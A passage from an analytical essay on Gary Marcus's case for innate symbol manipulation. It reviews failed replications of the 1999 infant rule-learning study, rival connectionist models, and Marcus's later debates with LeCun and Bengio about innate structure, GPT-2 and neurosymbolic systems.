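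A null result can also mean that the task is a poor measure. Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?*, retested infants from one of the ManyBabies laboratories when they were 11 to 18 months old. The 74 infants with usable data still showed no preference, and an infant's first score barely predicted the second. Wagner and colleagues suggest that looking times in this task may depend mostly on temporary states such as attention and tiredness. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, say that the methods of infant research in general have limits that larger samples cannot overcome.

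Seven-month-olds therefore do not reliably show the 1999 effect in this task, and whether they can learn such rules remains open. Marcus loses his most striking evidence that the ability appears early and without instruction, but his argument about adults who complete "a blicket is a" does not depend on the infant results.

### Statistics over what?

In 1999 two connectionists, James McClelland and the psychologist David Plaut, accepted the data but argued that statistical learning might explain the results without any rules. They agreed that a network can generalize to a new item only if the item activates some units whose connections training has already adjusted. But this overlap with earlier items can arise in the network's learned internal representations even when it is absent from the input, and a seven-month-old has had months of listening in which to form such representations.

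Their simplest suggestion was that the syllables differed in some way the experimenters had not controlled, such as loudness. If an ABB sentence happened to be loud–soft–soft in both training and test, an infant could recognize the pattern without any rule. Later measurements show that the worry was reasonable. The syllable lengths that Geambașu and colleagues list for the second experiment range from 217 to 415 milliseconds. Both ABA test sentences were long–short–long, as were nine of the 16 ABA training sentences. The other seven were short–long–short, so length was at best a weak cue. Visser and colleagues made their syllables nearly equal in length, pitch and loudness, which would explain their null result if the original infants had relied on such differences. It would not explain why Dutch infants failed with the original recordings.

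McClelland and Plaut also suggested that the ear might code each sound relative to its neighbours. "Very loud, loud, loud" and "medium, soft, soft" would then both become "louder, softer, softer", and a pattern learned at one volume would carry over to another.

McClelland and Plaut's most important proposal was that perception might register whether a syllable is the same as a recent one. An AAB sentence would then produce the sequence "same, different" and an ABB sentence "different, same". A learner could pick up these sequences statistically and apply them to new syllables. McClelland and Plaut pointed out that Marcus's rule learner also has to notice sameness, since it could not otherwise discover that the first item equals the third, so a statistical learner can be allowed the same information.

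Marcus replied that he had made the point about overlap himself but had drawn the opposite conclusion, since people often have to generalize to items that do not overlap with earlier ones. On sameness, Marcus and colleagues had noted that a system can detect a repetition only if it stores the first item and compares the second with it. Most network models of language had no mechanism for this. Both sides thus allowed for a mechanism that compares any two syllables. McClelland and Plaut treated the comparison as perception that supplies data to statistical learning, while Marcus regarded it as an operation over variables.

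The infants' task also requires less than the copying in Marcus's argument. An infant who looks longer at "wo fe fe" has to notice whether two syllables match, but not produce a missing word. Marcus tested the simple recurrent network on prediction, where it had to complete "wo fe" with "wo", which is a one-to-one mapping. Noticing a match is a same-different judgment, and Geiger and colleagues' networks with distributed inputs could extend that judgment to new items. Even a solid infant result would therefore not have shown that infants can do something those networks cannot.

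### The rival models

Within a year, researchers had proposed at least nine models of the infant data. *Relations between Variables* sorts them by whether they contain an operation that applies to every possible item.

Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes built the most serious model without such an operation. They added a second hidden layer to the simple recurrent network, and during the test they froze the connections between the two hidden layers. The connections from the input units to the first hidden layer could still change, so the network could learn to treat new words like old ones. After training on "ga ta ga", it needed less learning for "wo fe wo" than for "wo fe fe", because the frozen connections already handled the ABA pattern. Altmann and Dienes took this difference to correspond to the infants' shorter looking at consistent sentences.

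Marcus accepted that the model arguably reproduced the original results, but he doubted that it had learned the rule. He and Shoba Bandi Rao devised a test to distinguish the model's behavior from rule learning. After ABA training, the network learned to treat "wo fe wo" like "ga ti ga". It then received "fe wo fe", which follows the rule, and "fe wo wo", which breaks it. The network did better on "fe wo wo", apparently because it had learned that "wo" comes last. If infants worked the same way, they would look longer at "fe wo fe". Marcus and Bandi Rao found that infants looked longer at "fe wo wo", as they would if they had learned the rule. The test was well designed, but it relied on the same kind of looking-time measurement that later failed to replicate, so it no longer counts strongly against the model.

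Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin used a nearly standard simple recurrent network that represented words by their phonetic features and had an extra unit for word boundaries. During the test, it predicted boundaries better in inconsistent sentences than in consistent ones. They proposed that infants look longer when boundaries are easier to find. Marcus objected that this explanation requires infants to find boundaries in the test sentences but not in the training sentences, although the pauses between words were 250 milliseconds in both. Christiansen and Curtin also didn't test whether the difference between consistent and inconsistent sentences was larger than chance.

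In Marcus's view, the other models worked because each contained an operation over variables:

- Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained a simple recurrent network with an external teacher. The teacher gave the target 1 when two syllables were the same and 0 when they differed. The network learned to detect repetition, and this helped it with sentences made of new syllables.
- Thomas Shultz used one input unit and one output unit for each position in the sentence. The unit's activation gave the word, so "ga" was 1, "li" was 3 and "ni" was 7. The network had to reproduce its input, and it did this more accurately for sentences that followed the pattern it had learned.
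- Michael Gasser and Eliana Colunga gave their model units that measure how similar two words are. These units worked for any pair from the start and did not depend on training.
- Lokendra Shastri and Soowon Chang linked a single hidden unit to the units for "first word" and "third word". The link makes both fire in the same rhythm, which binds them to the same word. Shastri and Chang presented this as a way for neurons to carry out a rule, not as an alternative to rules.
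- Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus tested their network with and without a memory that works like a set of registers and a device that compares its contents with the current word. Only the version with these parts reproduced the infant results.

Dominey and Ramus provide the best evidence for Marcus's verdict, because they compared two versions of the same model. They acknowledged that the comparing device is not typical of theories based on association, and that the infants cannot be learning only surface statistics. The evidence from the other models is less direct. Marcus stated that every model with an operation over variables can capture the results, but in his table he gave only Dominey and Ramus's model a plain "yes" for generalizing to new words. He gave four others, including those of Shultz and of Seidenberg and Elman, a "probably yes".

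### Can the thesis fail?

If Marcus can find a rule in every network that succeeds, his thesis may be true only by definition. His response to Altmann and Dienes's network partly answers this objection. He did not find a rule in the network, even though it arguably matched the original data. Instead he looked for a new case where the network and the rule would make different predictions. His thesis could have failed this test, because if infants had behaved like the network, a model without operations over variables would have explained the results better than one with them.

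The risk of circularity is greater when Marcus attributes a model's success to a rule that the model's makers did not intend. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, he had proposed that a network implements a symbolic theory only if it makes the same predictions as the theory and its intermediate states match the theory's.

Shultz's model passes only part of this test. If one hidden unit averages the first and third words and sends the result to both of their output units, while another copies the middle word, the sentence "ga li ga", coded as 1, 3, 1, comes out unchanged. The first hidden unit holds the value that the first and third words share, so it looks very much like a variable, and the second condition seems to be met. But Marcus worked this out from a simplified version, because Shultz had not reported his trained network's weights.

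The predictions match less well. Given "ga li li" (1, 3, 3), the same network returns 2, 3, 2 and is wrong by 1 in two positions. Given "ga ni ni" (1, 7, 7), it returns 4, 7, 4 and is wrong by 3 in two positions. Both sentences break the rule "the first word equals the third" in the same way, but the second produces three times the error because Shultz's code puts "ni" further from "ga". On Shultz's measure, infants should therefore be more surprised by the second. A rule that tests only whether two words are the same gives no reason to expect this difference. Marcus could say that the network measures how much words differ, but that would be a different rule from the one he attributed to the infants.

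It is unclear where to look for the rule in Seidenberg and Elman's model. Marcus argued that the teacher's rule must be essential, because a nearly identical network without the teacher fails. He also complained that they had not explained how neurons could implement the teacher. This is a fair objection to the model as an account of how infants learn, since something has to supply the teacher's answers. But it does not show that the trained network follows a rule, because a teacher can use an exact rule to mark the answers of a student who learns only a rough approximation of it. By Marcus's own conditions, one would have to check whether the network's hidden units signal sameness for any two syllables or only for syllables like those in training.

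Visser and colleagues, who cite a 2019 review of these models by Raquel Alhama and Willem Zuidema, consider the dispute between symbolic and statistical accounts unresolved. They note that psychologists have no decisive test for either kind of learning. Researchers now have something close to one for networks, because they can swap parts of a network's internal activity, as Wu and colleagues did. They can't do this to an infant, so even a reliable looking-time effect would leave open which mechanism produced it.

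## The later dispute with LeCun and Bengio over innate structure

Marcus also used the infant experiments to argue that the machinery for extending rules may be innate, meaning present before learning. Chapter 6 of *The Algebraic Mind* adds to this argument that the standard networks had failed to acquire parts of symbol manipulation, so nobody could assume that some other system would acquire it from experience alone. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus pointed out that his conclusion had been mild, since he had written that the evidence was "consistent with" innate symbol manipulation but did not guarantee it. He was sure only that "something has to be innate", because a creature with no built-in means of learning could never learn.

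Both arguments are weaker now. The infant result did not replicate in the large 2026 study, and Wu and colleagues' transformer learned to store values under names without being designed to. Marcus also cited honeybees, which can work out the sun's direction under lighting conditions they have never experienced. This is good evidence for one specialized built-in function, but not for general machinery that works with any variable.

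Chapter 6 also deals with how genes could build such machinery, given that a brain has vastly more connections than the genome has genes. Marcus's answer, developed in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004), is that genes direct processes of growth rather than list each connection, and that many cells can follow the same instructions. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he names some of these processes: cells divide, specialize, migrate and die, and their fibres grow towards particular targets. Mice whose neurons cannot signal to each other still develop the basic structure of a newborn brain. Experience then rewires this structure. Natural selection should favour built-in skills where mistakes are deadly, as they are for a baby ibex on a cliff.

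The main opposing account was *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), by Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and four colleagues. They distinguished innate representations, which in a network are specific patterns of connection weights, from innate architecture and innate timing of development. They accepted the last two but doubted that the cortex has innate representations. One reason was that cortical tissue moved to another region, or given input from another sense, takes on much of its new role. Marcus replied that embryonic cells elsewhere in the body are just as flexible, yet nobody attributes the formation of organs such as the stomach to learning.

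In 2018 Marcus described Bates and Elman as holding a nearly blank-slate view, which exaggerates how much they differ from him. His own registers and treelets are mostly architecture in their sense, because they are ways of connecting units and hold no knowledge until something fills them. The two books differ mainly on how much specialized architecture there is.

### The 2017 debate with LeCun

On 5 October 2017, Marcus debated Yann LeCun at New York University about whether artificial intelligence needs more innate structure. LeCun worked at Facebook and had developed convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors at every position in an image. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness hosted the debate and, in its announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, described LeCun as favoring general mechanisms for learning from the environment.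 Marcus thought that systems built this way would be too limited.

Marcus proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start. Some came from his book, such as operations over variables, structured representations and the distinction between kinds and individuals. Others came from Elizabeth Spelke's research on infants, such as objects, sets and places. The list also included causality and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. By Marcus's account, the moderator, David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun said that none of the ten needed to be innate.

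To make the disagreement more exact, Marcus wrote cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a, and Marcus thought LeCun wanted all three to approach zero. But every learner needs some procedure for generalizing and some way of encoding its input, so neither a nor r can be exactly zero, and the dispute was about how much to build in.

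Marcus's test case was a set of game-playing programs made by DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had reached superhuman strength without studying human games, and DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa". Marcus pointed out that programmers had supplied the rules, the board, the convolutional layers and a tree search, which explores possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on how they turn out. They had also exploited the symmetry of the board for Go, but not for chess, where it does not hold.

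DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had much less built in. Marcus assumed, without a test, that it could not have mastered Go, and inferred that the extra structure explained part of the later success. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, offers some evidence. It looked ahead using a learned model of the game instead of programmed rules, and it mastered Atari games as well as Go, chess and shogi. Some of the knowledge programmers had supplied could therefore be learned, but MuZero kept the built-in tree search.

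### LeCun's case for learning

In a 2022 essay, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that hand-coded knowledge had already failed once. Researchers could write rules for logic, but not for most of the world, where categories such as "chair" have no sharp definition. Networks learn such categories from examples. They also argued that a module that manipulates discrete symbols would obstruct training, because back-propagation needs functions whose output changes smoothly with the weights.

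They also argue, against Marcus, that human common sense comes mostly from simulating what would happen next, using a model of the world learned from experience. In their view, symbols came late, as tools for cooperation, like maps and rituals. If this is right, a built-in symbol module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck that human thought does not have. But the account explains little about infants and animals, where Marcus had looked for his evidence.

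LeCun's alternative is a machine that learns by predicting. It can learn from video without labels by predicting each frame from the one before. In a design he published in 2022, one module encodes the current situation, another predicts how it would change under various actions, and the system picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Marcus noted that this design has six built-in modules, and that training cannot alter the part that computes the machine's "discomfort". He also liked to quote LeCun's 1989 conclusion that generalization improves with the amount of built-in knowledge.

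LeCun accepts some innate structure, but convolution assumes only that a pattern can be recognized in the same way wherever it appears in an image. That assumes much less than built-in representations of sets or causes would.

### Did LeCun change his mind?

The two sides often failed to distinguish whether structure must be innate, whether it must be symbolic, and whether current systems have it. Convolution, for example, is innate but not symbolic, and children learn long multiplication, which is symbolic, at school. A network today might also manipulate symbols whether or not it needs to.

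Browning and LeCun thought the main issue was whether symbol manipulation can be learned, and they took Marcus to believe that a system without it at the start will never have it. Marcus replied that it might be learnable, as he had allowed in 2001. He thought that either symbol manipulation is innate, or something innate but undiscovered makes it possible to acquire. This is hard to dispute, since LeCun also thinks a learner needs a suitable architecture.

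Marcus also called the essay "a monumental concession", because it says everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had wanted to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors. But the 2022 essay also says that the goal is for a system to use symbols correctly in the world, not to manipulate them internally. Marcus quotes the Stanford professor Christopher Manning, who also sensed "some evolution" in LeCun's position. The essay does not present itself as a change of mind, so the claim that LeCun changed his position is other people's interpretation.

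Marcus's *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, which followed the release of ChatGPT, presents LeCun's criticisms of language models as views Marcus could have written. Marcus and LeCun agreed that larger language models would not be enough, but LeCun's remedy was to learn better models of the world, and he did not ask for built-in operations over variables.

### Bengio and deliberate reasoning

Marcus agreed more with Yoshua Bengio, whom he debated at the Mila institute in Montreal on 23 December 2019. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, and differed over terminology and history. Earlier in 2019, Bengio and his colleagues had already written that machine learning seemed weak at generalizing beyond the training distribution, the range of cases that training examples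 come from.

Bengio wanted to solve this within deep learning. He called the aim "System 2 deep learning", after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. The readings he chose, listed on Montreal.AI's page *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, include two proposals for achieving it.

"Recurrent Independent Mechanisms" divides a network into small modules that work mostly independently. At each step the modules compete for the input and only the winners update, so the network can reuse what one module has learned in new combinations. "A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms" uses changes in the world to discover causes. Such a change usually alters only one of the mechanisms behind what is observed. A model that has correctly learned what causes what then needs to relearn only that part, so fast adaptation is a sign that the model has the causes right.

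He expected deep learning architectures to reach human-like reasoning, and his most general argument was the example of the brain. "Humans also use some kind of neural nets in their brains," he told Communications of the ACM for *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through* (2022). This example shows that some network can reason, which Marcus never denied. The brain might be a network that carries out symbol manipulation, as Marcus proposed in his 2001 book.

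Marcus's own reports show that much of the dispute depended on what "symbol manipulation" meant. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) recalls that Bengio talked in the debate about passing variables by name, a standard technique in symbolic programming. In 2022, Marcus wrote that Bengio had explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation. Both reports may be true. Marcus defined symbol manipulation as having variables, instances, bindings between them and operations over the variables. By that definition, a network that binds names to values manipulates symbols even if its designer dislikes the term.

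The term "deep learning" was equally loose. In a 2018 tweet quoted in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018), LeCun defined it as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions" and said it would be part of the solution, and Marcus agreed. But a network that learned to bind variables by gradient descent would satisfy both definitions, so each side could claim it as a success.

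### From the training space to deep learning

The friendly phase with LeCun ended in January 2018 over Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018). The paper lists ten limits of the technique, and LeCun dismissed it as "mostly wrong". Marcus attributed many of these limits to the failure to generalize outside the training space, which he had earlier found with even and odd numbers. For evidence about newer networks, he relied on work such as Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's, in which recurrent networks failed to combine familiar parts in new ways.

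Marcus's argument became broader and less exact during the later dispute. The Algebraic Mind had defined the training space by individual feature values. In 2018 Marcus described it as a cloud of points around the training examples, and in 2020 he equated it with Bengio's training distribution. One of his 2020 examples is a vision system that fails to recognize a school bus lying on its side in the snow. The picture is unusual, but its individual pixel values are not new, so training independence does not explain the mistake. The later argument covers many more failures, but they have no single demonstrated cause.

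Marcus's goal changed too, from explaining the mind to making machines reliable. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he welcomed systems in which separate symbolic and neural parts work side by side, such as Google Search, which combines a large graph of facts with language networks. He also wanted stored knowledge, explicit reasoning and internal models of the current situation. Browning and LeCun replied that people had worked on hybrids since the 1980s and that in many cases these were not nearly as good as neural networks.

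### The objection from GPT-2

After OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019, readers could use *The Algebraic Mind* to argue against Marcus himself. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs with correct agreement, irregular verbs and nested clauses, which no program could do in 2001. The book had called for networks with better built-in structure, and researchers had since supplied it in the form of memory cells, attention and finally the transformer. GPT-2 therefore looked like a success for the book.

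In September 2019 Marcus wrote that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, building the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. Yet he had argued in 2001 that a network can implement a symbolic process without its makers noticing, so the lack of an obvious mechanism proves little. Either GPT-2 had some form of compositionality, or people can be wrong about how much of language requires it. Marcus's critics could fairly say that either result would matter to the study of the mind.

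Marcus's 2020 paper answers the general argument with examples of GPT-2's mistakes. When a prompt described someone leaving clothes at the dry cleaner's and not picking them up, GPT-2 placed them "at my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but wrong. Marcus concluded that GPT-2 predicted plausible words without keeping track of the situation, in effect accepting that a system can write fluently without understanding much.

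This was a fair account of GPT-2, but Marcus also predicted that systems without detailed, structured internal models "will forever resemble GPT-2". Current language models answer such questions easily, so the prediction can be right only if they have acquired such internal models. Some evidence suggests they have. Yang and colleagues found attention heads in a later transformer that represent roles largely separately from the words that fill them. That would support the book's claim that successful networks implement operations over variables. It would also mean that a network can learn these operations from text, which Marcus had thought unlikely.

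Several of his other examples are also out of date. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as that of "schmister", a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A language model can now use such a word once a prompt defines it. He also wrote that deep learning had little to offer on commonsense questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and that it might be "approaching a wall". These claims were wrong as forecasts of what networks would be able to do. His complaint about reliability is harder to dismiss, because a system can solve very hard problems and still make mistakes on easy ones.

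### Code interpreters and proof checkers

Marcus attributes part of this progress to symbols. In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that language models had improved because companies let them write and run code. A code interpreter is a symbolic system, so he considers these models hybrid, or "neurosymbolic". He is right by the standard he set in 2022, which counts any system that uses both symbols and neural networks as a hybrid.

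But this standard is easy to meet. The book was about machinery inside the mind, and a person who uses a calculator does not have one in the brain. The interpreter also only runs the program. The network writes it, choosing the variables and the operations over them, and it learned to do so from data. Code interpreters therefore support Marcus's claim that symbolic tools are useful, but they count against his doubts about what networks can learn.

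Mathematics allows a better comparison, because systems have attempted similar problems with and without symbolic parts. In 2024, two DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 is a clear hybrid, in which a language model suggests extra points or lines and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that a program could check. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems by writing proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker, which showed that a symbolic part was no longer necessary for finding proofs at that level.

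AI systems have since solved long-open mathematical problems, which refutes the idea that such systems cannot carry out long abstract reasoning. These results do not settle whether they need symbolic parts, even when a system works with a proof checker, because the checker's role varies. If it rejects bad steps during the search or supplies the reward during training, it helps produce the proof. If it only certifies the finished result, it adds confidence but does not explain how the network reasons.

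*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) directly tests combining the two approaches. It presents a program with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning. The program searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public test puzzles at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, more than either achieved alone. This supports hybrids where computing power is scarce. But two solvers that make different mistakes usually do better together, whatever their design, and the contest's hardware limits exclude the largest models.

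Bengio now works mainly on AI safety. LeCun has left Meta to build systems based on learned world models. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun was raising $1 billion for the venture. If its systems learn from video to keep track of objects, places and causes, with none of these built in, LeCun will have a direct answer to much of Marcus's list from 2017.
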